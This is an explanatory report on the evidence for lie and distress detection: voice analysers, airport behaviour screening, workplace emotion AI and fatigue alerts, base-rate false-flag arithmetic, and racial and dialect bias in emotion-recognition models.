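The machines may have made arrestees more honest. In an earlier survey at the same jail, without voice analysis, 40% of arrestees lied about recent drug use, compared with 14% in the later one. The men in both surveys knew they would give urine samples, but only those in the later one heard that a computer program would detect deceptive answers. People answer more honestly if they think somebody can check, which psychologists call the bogus pipeline effect. The two surveys took place at different times and the earlier one was longer, so the fall may have other causes too. A convincing fake machine should work just as well, and the effect may fade once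 people learn how inaccurate the real ones are. A suspect who believes in the machine may also be more likely to confess falsely after "failing". The National Institute of Justice's article mentions reports of false confessions in investigations that used voice stress analysis.

### Benefit claimants in Britain

According to Adams, Oldfield and colleagues in *Voice Risk Analysis Pilots*, British local councils began testing LVA on housing benefit and council tax benefit claims in 2007. An operator asked claimants scripted questions over the phone while the software analysed their voices. Councils fast-tracked claims from callers rated "low risk". Callers rated "high risk" had to send more documents and might face a second interview or a home visit. Staff also checked a random sample of just under a tenth of the low-risk claims, which made it possible to estimate how much the system missed.

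The trials cost £2.16 million and the evaluation covered 45,000 calls, according to The Irish Times' *UK drops lie detector plans for welfare cheats*. Only 5 of 23 pilots counted as successes. A job centre in Nottingham had already reported that only 37% of the people first identified as lying actually were, according to Golding's *Job centres to scrap lie detector tests for benefit claimants* (2009). The Department for Work and Pensions' *Freedom of Information request 3039/2011* (2011) confirmed that the department had decided against the technology because it could not conclude that the technology worked "effectively and consistently" on benefits.

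A hostile but detailed blog post, Ministry of Truth's *Capita still peddling pseudoscience to local authorities*, used trial data obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. About half of the high-risk claimants whom staff checked had made incorrect claims, compared with just over a fifth of the low-risk claimants. The post labels these figures sensitivity and specificity, but explains them as the shares given here. High-risk claims were therefore more than twice as likely to be wrong as low-risk ones, the most favourable result in any of the voice trials.

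These trial results are weak evidence for the software, because the operators also heard what claimants said, and scripted questions can expose a false claim without any voice analysis. The department said that it had not examined the technology itself, and that the scripts and training seemed to have worked. A further 1,390 high-risk claimants received no follow-up, many because staff thought they were obviously genuine, so the share of wrong claims was probably lower among all flagged people than among those checked. The share of checked high-risk claims that were wrong ranged from 10–15% in the worst trial to more than 90% in the best.

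The system also missed most of the problems that staff found. In Lambeth, staff identified 192 overpaid claimants during the first phase, and the system had rated only 29 of them high risk. In Harrow, it had rated 16 out of 90 high risk. Since staff checked so few low-risk claims, the real share it missed was probably higher.

Councils nevertheless reported large savings. Harrow's figure fell from £420,000 to £336,000 and then to £110,000 in less than a year. The first figure was calculated as if all 132 people who refused the voice assessment would otherwise have cheated, and so would 500 people who had been rated low risk and then said they no longer qualified. Some of those 500 may have been frightened into honesty, but others had probably just found a job or moved house.

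Use of the software continued after the national trials ended. Southwark Council was using it to check council tax discounts in 2012, and the outsourcing company Capita held the rights to supply it to the British public sector. Bloodworth reported in *Three things you should know about benefit fraud 'lie detector' tests* that 24 of 200 councils had used such software or were considering it.

### Behaviour officers at American airports

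The largest test of whether signs of stress can reveal a threat used people instead of software. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, rolled out Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) in 2007. By 2012, TSA had spent about $900 million on the programme, and about 3,000 officers were watching passengers at 176 airports for signs of stress, fear or deception.

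Officers learned 94 signs and scored passengers on a points system. A passenger who passed a set number of points had to go through a search and a casual conversation, which took 13 minutes on average. If more signs appeared, or the search turned up something like a forged document, the officers called the police.

The fullest account of the results is GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013), from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. At 49 airports over two years, SPOT produced this record:

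| Stage | Passengers |
|---|---|
| Officers referred for extra screening | about 61,000 |
| Officers then referred to the police | about 8,700 |
| Police arrested | 365 |

About 1 referral in 167 ended in an arrest. At 13 minutes per referral, that is about 36 hours of extra screening per arrest, not counting police time or the hours spent watching the queue. The recorded reasons for arrest included drugs, undeclared currency, immigration offences and outstanding warrants, but not terrorism. TSA officials said other agencies had received 50 to 60 referrals to check for possible terrorist links, but had rarely, if ever, told TSA the results.

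These figures do not show whether SPOT was better than picking passengers at random, because nobody knows how many arrests random searches would have produced. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, had tried to answer this in a 2011 study that compared about 23,000 passengers referred by SPOT with about 72,000 selected at random. It found that SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on the outcome measured. The outcomes that counted as high-risk included carrying forged documents and being arrested.

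GAO found that the comparison between passengers referred by SPOT and those picked at random was unfair. If an officer needs to record 4 points to pull a passenger aside and 6 to call the police, a passenger referred by SPOT starts the search with at least 4 points and needs at most 2 more. A passenger picked at random may start with none and need all 6. The police would therefore see more of the SPOT group and make more arrests in it, even if both groups contained the same number of offenders.

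The officers also knew which passengers SPOT had selected and may have searched them more thoroughly. Some officers called out a number such as "seven" and took the seventh passenger instead of following the random procedure. Local officials left certain kinds of passenger out of the random group because they thought it unreasonable to search them. Excluding these potentially lower-risk people would have made the random group look riskier and SPOT look less effective, so the errors did not all favour the programme. GAO judged the study inconclusive but did not find that SPOT had failed.

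In separate research on human lie detection, reviews covering more than 400 studies found that people spot deception from behaviour about 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. One review found that trained people, such as police officers, did no better than untrained ones. Another found that liars tend to move their hands and legs less, contrary to the popular belief that they fidget.

DHS objected that much of this research had nothing to do with airports. GAO answered that some of it covered high-stakes cases, such as police interviews with an accused murderer. GAO also described a 2010 study of a similar programme at an airport abroad. Passengers selected for their behaviour were more likely than randomly chosen passengers to face further questioning, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared them with people of similar physical appearance. The researchers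 attributed the original difference to profiling. The study was small, but it suggests that a programme could appear successful while selecting people for how they look.

Some American officers also suspected their colleagues of profiling. GAO interviewed 25 randomly chosen officers at four airports, and 5 said they had seen profiling by race, national origin or appearance. Another 7 officers contacted GAO to report it. An internal inquiry at Newark concluded that one manager had directed some profiling, and TSA fired the manager. In Boston, the department's inspector general found evidence of "appearance profiling" but no racial profiling to meet quotas. The SPOT database had no field for race, so nobody could check for racial profiling nationally.

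The signs were also open to interpretation. Some officers made no referrals in two years, while others averaged up to 26 for every 160 hours worked. When GAO reanalysed the department's data, 18 of 41 signs were associated with at least one high-risk outcome, but 20 were associated with passengers who were not high-risk. The data had too many gaps to show which signs worked, and they did not justify relying on all of them.

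The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) shortened its list of behavioural signs to 36. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found no valid evidence for 28 of them in *Aviation Security* (2017). Only 3 of the 178 sources TSA had offered provided sufficient evidence, according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *TSA Unable to Scientifically Validate Behavior Detection Program* (2017). GAO also reported that year that TSA had data on the effectiveness of its checkpoint searches and explosives dogs, but not of its behaviour detection. By then TSA had begun to move behaviour officers into ordinary screening work.

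### Automated screening of faces and heads

Software might notice signs that human observers miss. GAO's 2013 review described automated analysis of faces, voices and movement as promising but at an early stage, and described asking travellers unexpected questions as promising too. The EU pilot iBorderCtrl was an attempt to combine automated analysis with a standard interview. It scored travellers' faces as they answered an avatar's questions.

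iBorderCtrl's lie detector had undergone little testing. Researchers at Manchester Metropolitan University had about 30 volunteers answer an avatar's questions about packing a suitcase, some truthfully and some not, and reported an accuracy of roughly 75%. The volunteers were playing a role and risked nothing if the software caught them lying. If the software was right about three answers in four, it would wrongly mark about 4 of an honest traveller's 16 answers as lies. The Intercept's reporter got that result, although one person's result could easily be a coincidence.

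Patrick Breyer, then a German member of the European Parliament, asked the EU's research agency for the project's documents, including its ethical and legal assessments. The agency refused, largely to protect the commercial interests of the companies involved, and Breyer sued. In December 2021 the EU's General Court ruled that the agency should have considered releasing more, but accepted that much of the material could remain secret. The Court of Justice rejected Breyer's appeal in 2023. The project had ended in 2019. It cost the EU about €4.5 million and did not lead to regular use at any border.

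Vibraimage, from the Russian company Elsys, measures how fast and how far a person's head moves in video and converts this into scores for states such as aggression, stress and anxiety. Elsys claims that the tiny head movements people make to keep their balance vary with their emotions. But people's heads also move because they are cold, tired or have a tremor, and emotions would need to have an effect distinct from these.

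Russian security staff used Vibraimage at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, and companies in Japan have also sold it for security. James Wright, who studied the technology in *Suspect AI* (2021), found little reliable evidence that it works, and much of the published research came from people connected with its developer, Elsys. Officials' willingness to buy it is not evidence that the people it flagged were dangerous.

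### What was still in use in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security ended Quiet Skies, a related programme in which air marshals followed selected passengers and noted behaviour such as sweating, fidgeting and rapid blinking. The department said the programme had cost about $200 million a year without stopping a single attack. This is limited evidence that the programme didn't work, since attacks on planes are so rare that even a good programme might never encounter one.

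Nemesysco still offered LVA for security and investigations, and CVSA's maker still sold to American police. Behavioral Signals, which says voice analysis can help predict intentions with more than 85% accuracy, was marketing to defence and intelligence agencies. These claims come from the companies, and only LVA and CVSA have been through an independent test like the one in Oklahoma.

The largest claimed use in prisons was in China. A manager at the company Taigusys told *The Guardian* in 2021 that its emotion recognition system was running in about 300 prisons and detention centres and could help prevent violence and suicide. Preventing suicide is closer to the medical purpose of distress detection than catching liars, but prisoners cannot easily refuse to be filmed, and the company's account of its installations does not show that the system is accurate. European law regulates such tools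 at borders but does not ban them outright.

### Choosing whom to question

DHS told GAO that SPOT was not meant to identify liars or terrorists. Officers looked for simple emotions such as fear or stress and sent people who showed them for closer screening. Supporters of voice analysers make a similar defence when they call them investigative tools. This defence is reasonable. A rough filter can be useful even if most of the people it picks out are innocent, because the search or conversation that follows can clear them.

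TSA's own strategic plan weakens this defence somewhat, because it said behaviour detection must be dedicated to finding people who intend to do harm. Even a filter has to pick out more of the right people than a cheaper method would, and SPOT was never shown to do this. The British trials came closest, but their results varied so widely between councils that an official could not have known whether the local system was working. In the Oklahoma jail, an officer who used CVSA to choose whom to question further would have picked truthful men at a slightly higher rate than liars.

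The treatment of people the filter does not select also matters. SPOT only added checks, so a calm attacker still went through the metal detector. The British system removed checks from callers it rated low-risk, so its mistakes let wrong claims through. More than a fifth of those callers turned out to have been overpaid.

Further questioning can also cause harm. Passengers flagged under SPOT went through a search and sometimes a police check, and claimants rated high-risk had to wait longer for money they might need for rent.

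Random selection is the obvious alternative. It costs no more per search, it doesn't single out anxious people, and a calm attacker is as likely to be searched as a frightened tourist.

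## How is distress detection used on workers and job applicants?

Employers use distress-detection software to coach staff during calls, set pay, choose applicants, offer help or wake tired drivers. The products score stress, burnout, energy, empathy or "sentiment", and few report "distress" by name. Workplace software can analyse an employee's voice on every call for years, whereas SPOT officers watched an airport passenger for a few minutes.

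### Coaching during calls

The American insurer MetLife monitors the pitch and tone of its call-centre agents, according to The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows*, which summarises a 2026 feature. The New York Times reported in 2019 that MetLife used software from the company Cogito, which analysed each call and put icons on the agent's screen: a speedometer for talking too fast, a coffee cup for sounding sleepy, a heart for too little empathy. Supervisors could review a tally of the alerts and got a notice if an agent minimised the window. By MetLife's own figures, customer satisfaction rose by 13%, but the rise may have had other causes.

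In *Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023), a customer service representative describes similar prompts. If the software didn't rate her as "perky enough", she got a "whisper" prompting her to smile more. In 2026 Burger King was piloting a headset chatbot called Patty that rates how friendly employees are to customers.

Coaching is an easier task for the software than most other uses because it only requires detecting the emotion that listeners hear in an agent's voice, which an employer can check by asking customers. A supervisor who takes the coffee cup to mean that the agent really is tired is making a stronger claim. Someone with a low, even voice might trigger the coffee cup all day while wide awake.

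### Pay and performance scores

Supervisors traditionally judged call-center agents by listening to a sample of their calls. Software can score every call, which should be fairer to an agent whose worst call happened to be in the sample.

*AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) draws on a November 2025 survey of more than 700 British call-centre workers and on interviews with union representatives at eight call centres. In telecoms and finance, employers constantly recorded 81.3% of agents, typically with sentiment analysis. Representatives said that the resulting measures could change the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40%.

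It is unclear whether these systems analyse the voice. Sentiment analysis often means rating words as positive or negative, and developers and managers usually assured staff that the software looked only at the technical content of a call. The representatives doubted this. Many suspected that the software was sensitive to accents and could disadvantage neurodiverse employees, and some workers had seen their scores drop without explanation. An employer could cheaply test for sensitivity to accents by having people with different accents read the same script and comparing their scores.

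Some call centres let agents ask a manager to review a badly scored call, and Pannini and Benassi found that feelings about the software were less negative where this was easy. But many managers seemed to understand little about how the software scored calls. Such managers can correct an obvious mistake on one call but would struggle to spot a consistent bias, such as one against Glaswegians.

Automatic grading doesn't have to involve emotion. Co-op Legal Services in Britain uses OpenAI's technology to grade staff calls against more than 50 criteria, according to Tech Times UK's *You Are Being Watched* (2026). If a criterion is, for example, whether the agent explained a fee, a reviewer can check the grade against the recording, whereas a sentiment score gives the reviewer much less to check.

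Roemmich and colleagues interviewed a teacher who had taught remotely while software analysed her face and tone of voice for her performance metrics. Her employer used the results to tell teachers that they weren't expressing themselves "the right way" and might not be rehired. She had disagreed with an automated lesson plan and was trying to hide it.

### Hiring interviews and HireVue

HireVue, a Salt Lake City company, records job applicants on video as they answer set questions, and its software rates their suitability for the job. Employers mostly use it as a first filter when they have many applicants. By early 2021 the company had hosted more than 19 million video interviews for over 700 customers, according to SHRM, an American association for human resources staff.

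Until 2020, HireVue's software also analysed facial movements such as smiles and furrowed brows. According to EPIC, an American privacy group, HireVue said it collected "tens of thousands of data points" from each interview. EPIC complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about the company's claim to measure traits such as "emotional intelligence" and "social aptitudes". EPIC (2021) called the tools unproven, invasive and prone to bias.

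HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had removed visual analysis from all new assessments early in 2020 (HireVue, 2021). It explained that software had become so much better at analysing language that analysing the face no longer added much. Its chief executive, Kevin Parker, also told SHRM that what the face did add wasn't worth the public concern. SIGMA, the depression system, similarly got almost all of its useful information from words.

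HireVue was predicting job success, which employers can measure, though imperfectly. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said that facial movements did correlate with performance in certain customer-facing roles, where smiling might matter. Such a correlation can be real without the software detecting how the applicant feels, but it may not hold for everyone. Merve Hickok, a specialist in AI ethics, pointed out that culture and disability affect people's expressions, so someone with partial facial paralysis could be excellent with customers and still score badly.

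HireVue continued to analyse what applicants said. Its software transcribed the answers and assessed their content, and Parker said that it did not analyse accent or diction. But pauses and tone of voice were still small factors in the scores in early 2021, and the company was reviewing them for bias. WIRED's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) also reported that intonation and behaviour still played a part. Employers generally saw applicants sorted into tiers by their likelihood of success, so a small factor could move an applicant near the edge of one tier into another.

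HireVue made its announcement and published an outside audit on the same day. The auditors concluded that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", but they had examined only one kind, for people early in their careers.

Complaints continued after HireVue stopped analyzing faces. The American Civil Liberties Union alleges that HireVue and its customer Intuit denied a promotion to a deaf employee, who received a rejection email advising her to "practice active listening". Both companies dispute the claims. Software that scores a transcript depends on speech recognition, which may make more mistakes with a deaf speaker.

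Other companies still sell what HireVue gave up. The Californian start-up Imentiv AI offers to read applicants' emotions from their faces and voices, according to The Irish Times (2026).

### Stress and burnout monitoring

Well-being products come closest to the medical purpose of distress detection. Cisco's burnout score triggers a break for the agent. In an earlier British trial, workers wore Humanyze badges around their necks that tracked location and body language and inferred stress from tone of voice. According to ITPro's *Workplace monitoring*, the users included the consultancy Deloitte, a high-street bank and parts of the National Health Service, and 90% of workers opted in. So some workers will accept monitoring, at least when they can refuse it. Humanyze has said that employers receive only group-level data, which protects workers better than giving employers individual scores.

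Such products were still on sale in 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported in *AB 1883* (2026), its analysis of a bill to restrict inferences about workers' emotions, that at least one company sold identity badges with microphones and sensors. The Decoder reports that the furniture maker Framery has tested office chairs that measure heart rate, breathing rate and nervousness. Sensors can measure the first two directly, but nervousness has to be inferred from them, so the chair may wrongly classify a worker who has just run up the stairs as nervous.

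MorphCast's software analyses faces on video calls. A reporter for The Atlantic tried it during a meeting with her boss, and it rated her generally "amused", "determined" and "interested". The company moved its headquarters from Florence to the San Francisco Bay Area after the EU banned most emotion recognition at work.

*I Didn't Know I Looked Angry* compared a facial emotion-recognition tool with office workers' own accounts of how they felt. Fifteen people at a technology company used the tool for a day and kept a diary of their emotions. The tool's readings did not match the diaries well, and adding information about what people were doing at work raised the agreement only to 58.6% at best. The sample was small and diaries can be wrong, but a manager who relied on the tool would often have misjudged how these people said they felt.

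A company that collects data to help people can also use it for other purposes. Boyd and Andalibi (2023) analysed 86 patent applications for emotion recognition at work. The applicants often claimed to reveal workers' internal states as well as their expressions, and many of the actions they proposed would affect people's jobs. In one patent, they suggest that an employer could use the information for "laying-off underperforming employees" and for promoting those with a positive attitude towards customers. Most patents are never commercialised, so these documents are better evidence of what inventors hope to sell than of what employers do.

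### What workers say about it

Roemmich and colleagues interviewed 15 American workers for about 90 minutes each in 2021. Six knew their employers used such software. The other nine imagined how they would react if, for example, the cameras already in their workplace could read emotions.

The main complaint was about privacy. Several people accepted that an employer may care how staff behave in front of customers but thought how staff feel was none of its business. One compared records of emotions to medical records. Another had no objection to surveys about feelings, because she could choose whether and how to answer. More accurate detection would not remove this objection. A teacher said she wouldn't want her employer to know she was happy, either.

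Some monitored workers described worse consequences. In one call centre, video tracking contributed to a review that rated an employee as dissatisfied, and managers began to doubt the employee's ability to do the job. The employer had asked for written consent, but staff believed they had to sign to keep their jobs. A healthcare aide said a pregnant colleague felt forced to reveal her pregnancy when managers raised her negative emotions and lack of warmth with patients. The colleague later had to choose between improving and quitting, and she left.

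These accounts give only one side of events, and some are second-hand. Workers may not know exactly what their employers' software did, and fifteen interviews can't show how common such cases are.

In *Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues (2023) analysed written answers from 395 American adults. Most came from a sample matched to the population by age, sex and race. The rest came from an extra sample of people of colour, transgender and non-binary people, and people with experience of mental illness. Participants read 28 short scenarios, such as an employer using emotion AI to diagnose mental illness early, then described in their own words any benefits and risks they saw.

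| What people wrote | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| It would not benefit them at all | 32% |
| Employers could notice problems and offer support | 30.6% |
| It could detect health conditions early | 15.9% |
| It could make the workplace safer | 10.9% |
| It would invade their privacy | 50.9% |
| It would produce wrong inferences that employers would believe | 36% |
| Employers could use it to fire people or deny them benefits or promotion | 33.4% |
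| They would change their behaviour to suit it | 7.6% |

The scenarios described only helpful uses, so participants had to think of the risks themselves, which makes the balance of their answers more striking. But most participants were imagining the software rather than experiencing it. The figures also count only people who raised a point unprompted, so the share who would agree with it if asked directly is probably higher, particularly for changing their behaviour.

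### The employer's case

Some participants described benefits. One, who has obsessive-compulsive disorder, said they could act sooner if software noticed a relapse before they did. Another thought it could alert his employer when he was overworked and burnt out. People often hide such problems because they fear the stigma, and an automatic alert could spare them from having to raise the subject themselves.

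Employers can also argue that they have a duty to keep staff safe and can't help with problems they don't know about. Jeffrey Stanton, who studies workplace monitoring at Syracuse University, told The Irish Times that cameras that track expressions could be useful if employers involve workers in the decision and never use the results for "negative feedback".

The health case for monitoring workers' distress depends on alerts leading to help, and on that help working. To test it, an employer could offer counselling and lighter workloads to every team, add monitoring to half of the teams at random, and compare sick leave and burnout a year later. More alerts, or a wellness app that staff say they like, would not show that anybody's health had improved. Roemmich and colleagues noted in 2023 that the claimed benefits of emotion AI for organisations were not scientifically well established. Tech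 Brew reported in 2026 that AI surveillance at work was spreading before there was strong evidence that it improves work.

Researchers know more about electronic monitoring in general than about emotion monitoring. In 2022 Daniel Ravid, Tara Behrend and colleagues pooled 94 samples of workers and found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, but monitored workers were somewhat more stressed. The studies covered practices such as keystroke logging and call recording, so they don't establish whether emotion monitoring is harmful. But a company that introduces monitoring to reduce stress should at least check that the monitoring isn't increasing it.

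### Masking

Monitoring can also make its own measurements less accurate, because workers may hide or fake their emotions. The remote teacher learned to lower her voice and control her face so that the software would not pick up stress. One of Corvite and colleagues' participants said she would "fake a smile" to keep her mental state from her employer. Faking may not be hard, since an uncomfortable smile was enough to earn a high score on a prototype that the office company WeWork once developed to track workers' moods with cameras.

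The hypothetical detector in the first section flagged 30 of 40 distressed people, a sensitivity of 75%. Suppose an employer buys it, and half of those 30 people sound cheerful because they fear for their jobs. The software now flags only 15 of the 40, so its sensitivity falls to 37.5%. The people with the most to lose probably try hardest to hide their distress, so the software may miss the employees whom a well-being programme should reach. A vendor's test on volunteers with no reason to hide distress would not reveal this problem.

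Masking also burdens workers. Sociologists use the term emotional labour for managing one's feelings and expressions to suit a job, as flight attendants do. Studies have linked it to stress and burnout. Monitored workers may have to do more of it, even when no customer is present. A disabled participant in Corvite and colleagues' survey expected to spend a "massive amount of energy" appearing normal while alone in their office.

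There is little direct evidence of how many workers successfully hide their distress, or for how long. But both studies give employers reason to doubt that workers are as calm as the dashboard indicates.

### Why fatigue alerts are on firmer ground

Roemmich and colleagues interviewed a manufacturing team leader who accepted that software could prevent accidents around dangerous machinery by spotting tired workers. She was much less comfortable with mood detection, because people often think she looks upset when she is happy. The evidence supports her distinction between detecting tiredness and detecting mood.

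Fatigue software for drivers typically tracks their eyelids with a camera. A common measure, PERCLOS, is the share of time the eyes are at least 80% closed. In the 1990s David Dinges and colleagues kept 14 volunteers awake for 42 hours and repeatedly tested how fast they reacted to a signal. The volunteers missed more signals as they got sleepier, and PERCLOS tracked these lapses better than the other alertness measures the researchers compared. A missed signal is a much better ground truth than a stranger's opinion of a face, and it is similar to the danger on the road, where a sleepy driver may fail to brake.

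Michael Fitzharris and colleagues (2017) studied an Australian truck fleet with cameras that monitored drivers' eyelids. At first the system only recorded signs of fatigue. When it began to warn drivers with a sound and a vibration, fatigue events fell by 66%. When managers also contacted drivers after an event, fatigue events fell to 95% below the original level.

The study wasn't a randomised trial, so other changes in the fleet could explain part of the fall. It counted fatigue events, not crashes, and one of the researchers worked for the company that makes the system. Even so, a driver whose eyes close less often at the wheel is almost certainly safer. An employee's "negative" mood scores, by contrast, may fall only because the employee has learned to smile.

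Other fatigue systems measure different signals. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* describes a headband that reads brain waves to detect microsleeps, which last a few seconds, and immediately alerts the wearer. Since July 2024 the EU has required drowsiness warnings in all newly registered cars, vans, lorries and buses, although many of these systems judge tiredness from steering instead of the face. EU law treats a driver's or pilot's fatigue as a physical state, so the ban on emotion recognition at work does not cover systems that detect it.

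Drivers have less reason to fool a fatigue alarm, because they also want to avoid a crash. Even a driver who forces their eyes open to keep the alarm from sounding is still looking at the road. The alarm sounds within seconds, while the driver can still pull over, and it is useful even if nobody else sees it. Burnout, by contrast, develops over months, and no single moment confirms that an alert was right.

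Fatigue detectors still make mistakes. Sunglasses can block the camera, software may misread people with naturally narrow eyes, and some people doze with their eyes partly open. In the Australian study, managers also received the alerts, and a company could use such records to discipline drivers instead of changing a dangerous schedule.

The evidence for fatigue alerts doesn't extend to other things the same cameras might track. The California committee's analysis describes employers using webcams to follow eye movements and facial expressions to judge whether staff are paying attention. Looking away from the screen doesn't necessarily mean an office worker is inattentive, because they may be thinking, whereas a lorry driver who looks away from the road for five seconds is in danger whatever the reason.

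## What goes wrong when the score feeds a decision?

Most people are not in distress on any given day. If a company runs a detector on its whole workforce, most of the people it flags will therefore be fine, even if the detector is fairly accurate.

### Why most flags can be wrong

The figures in this example are illustrative. A company screens 10,000 workers, 200 of whom are distressed, using software with a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%. The software flags 160 of the 200 and misses 40. It also flags 20% of the other 9,800 workers, which is 1,960 people. The share of flagged people who really are distressed, called the positive predictive value, is

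160 ÷ (160 + 1,960) ≈ 7.5%

A manager who takes a flagged worker aside to talk about their distress would be mistaken about 12 times out of 13.

Suppose a clinic uses the same software on 10,000 patients, half of them distressed. The software flags 4,000 distressed patients and 1,000 others, so 80% of its flags are right. That share is higher than in the company because the base rate, the share of people screened who are in distress, is 50% in the clinic and only 2% in the company, not because the software has improved.

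The same calculation is easier with odds. A flag is four times as common among distressed people as among others (80% against 20%), so it multiplies the odds of distress by four, which at this company raises them from 1:49 to 4:49. For most flags to be right, a flag would have to be more than 49 times as common among distressed workers as among others. At a sensitivity of 80%, that requires a specificity above 98%. SIGMA, the depression system, had a specificity of 90% and still missed four in ten of the people above the cutoff. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies this reasoning to courts that label defendants "high-risk" for violence, which is also rare, and notes that the main studies of those tools seldom report how many flags are right.

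Published accuracy figures for distress detectors mostly come from groups where distress is common, as in a clinic. *Performance of Automatic Speech Analysis in Detecting Depression* (Maran, Braquehais and colleagues, 2025) pooled 105 studies. Using the best result from each study, sensitivity was 84%, specificity was 83%, and 81% of flags were correct. Using the worst results, the figures were 63%, 60% and 64%. Among the studies that reported how many participants were depressed, the average was 45.9%. In a workforce where 2% are distressed, only about 9% of flags would be correct with the best sensitivity and specificity, and about 3% with the worst.

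*Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* comes closer to real use. It tested an Ellipsis Health model, which uses both words and voice, on recorded calls between an American health insurer's members and its case managers. The researchers removed the part of each call in which the member answered a depression questionnaire. On 671 calls that had not been used to develop the model, sensitivity and specificity were both 72%. More than half of these callers scored as depressed on the questionnaire, so about 77% of the flags would have been right, compared with 5% in the company above at the same sensitivity and specificity.

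The table shows how the company's results would change with the cutoff, assuming that the scores of distressed workers and those of other workers follow bell curves of equal width.

| Cutoff | Distressed workers flagged | Distressed workers missed | Others flagged by mistake | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 190 | 10 | 4,750 | 4% |
| Medium (the example above) | 160 | 40 | 1,960 | 7.5% |
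| High | 103 | 97 | 490 | 17% |
| Very high | 52 | 148 | 98 | 35% |

Even at the very high cutoff, where the software misses about three quarters of the distressed workers, most flags are wrong. The low cutoff might still be reasonable if a flag only triggers an email about a counselling service, since an unnecessary email does little harm. The low cutoff would be a bad choice for deciding whom to take off duty.

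Medicine has the same problem with rare diseases. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a breast cancer screening test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. At a base rate of 1%, about 7% of women who test positive once have cancer. Doctors can still use such a test because a scan or biopsy then shows who has cancer. A company has no comparable follow-up test for distress. It can ask the worker, but it could have asked all its workers without using the score.

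### Repeated monitoring

Call-centre software may produce new scores every week, and each week brings another chance of a mistake. Suppose the company sets its cutoff so that an unaffected worker has only a 5% chance of a false alarm in any week. If each week's errors were independent, the chance of a false alarm at some point in 50 weeks would be

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

Nearly every unaffected worker would get at least one false flag in a year, and the average would be two or three.

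In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because their causes, such as a woman's naturally high voice, tend to persist from week to week. Suppose that a tenth of the unaffected workers have voices that set off a false alarm 32% of the time, while the rest do so 2% of the time. The average is still 5%, but over 50 weeks each worker in that tenth gets about 16 false flags, and everybody else gets about one.

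A cautious manager might act only after three flags in a row. That rule would be excellent if errors were independent, because only about one unaffected worker in the company would meet it by chance in any given three weeks. With clustered errors, about 32 would, nearly all of them from the tenth of workers most prone to false flags. The manager would probably see those workers' three flags as strong evidence, even though the software had repeated the same mistake.

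There is some evidence that errors cluster. *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (Mitra, Romana and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, broke down the results of speech emotion models by speaker. Averaged over six emotions, the best model put about 68% of podcast clips in the class that listeners had chosen, but it got above 75% for only about 5% of speakers. On a smaller set of conversations recorded by Apple, 12% of speakers were above 75%. The researchers attribute much of this to listeners disagreeing about the labels and to a surplus of neutral clips in the training data. Scores rose a lot when they also accepted the model's second guess, which an employer who treats a score as a verdict wouldn't normally see.

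Monitoring more signals can increase false alarms, just as monitoring for more weeks can. In a demonstration with census data on about 30,000 people, *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) defined 15 "flags", such as being self-employed or working long hours, and treated everybody as innocent. Going by the prevalence figures, the average person matched about two of them. If a company monitors voice, face, typing and attendance, each with an independent 5% false-alarm rate, and reacts to any one of them, it would wrongly flag about 19% of unaffected workers at each check. Requiring several signals to agree would reduce false alarms, unless one cause, such as a bad cold, affects them all.

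### Who is misread more often

A buyer who knows only that the software is wrong about one person in ten on average can't tell who those people will be. Most research on who gets misjudged concerns software that labels emotions, and less concerns distress itself.

In the best-known early test for racial bias, *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, Rhue (2018) ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial services. Face++ rated Black players as twice as angry as white players on average, and Microsoft's Face API rated them as three times as contemptuous, according to The Conversation's *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*. The difference remained between players who smiled to the same degree, although with Microsoft's service it disappeared as the smiles got wider. A Black sales assistant might therefore have to be "over the top friendly"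 to count as pleasant, as Rhue put it in an interview with the University of Maryland's Smith Brain Trust (2022).

Those services are old, but newer models show a similar pattern. Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, ran two leading research models on a large collection of photographs and checked how many of the faces the models labelled angry, sad, contemptuous or disgusted were actually smiling or neutral.

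| Race, as judged by observers | Smiling | Neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% | 56% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% | 73% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% | 79% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% | 83% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% | 84% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% | 89% |

The differences from white faces were statistically significant except for smiling Latino faces. The table shows what share of the "negative" labels went to smiling or neutral faces, not how often a smiling person of each race gets such a label. A group that smiles more in photographs would have a higher figure for that reason alone. But even for white people, more than half of the negative labels went to faces that weren't visibly negative.

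Dialect can cause a similar error in text, which matters because many detectors rely on transcripts. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested emotion models on tweets. African Americans fluent in African American Vernacular English labeled the tweets that had the most features of that dialect. The models falsely detected anger and disgust in the dialect more than twice as often as in General American English.

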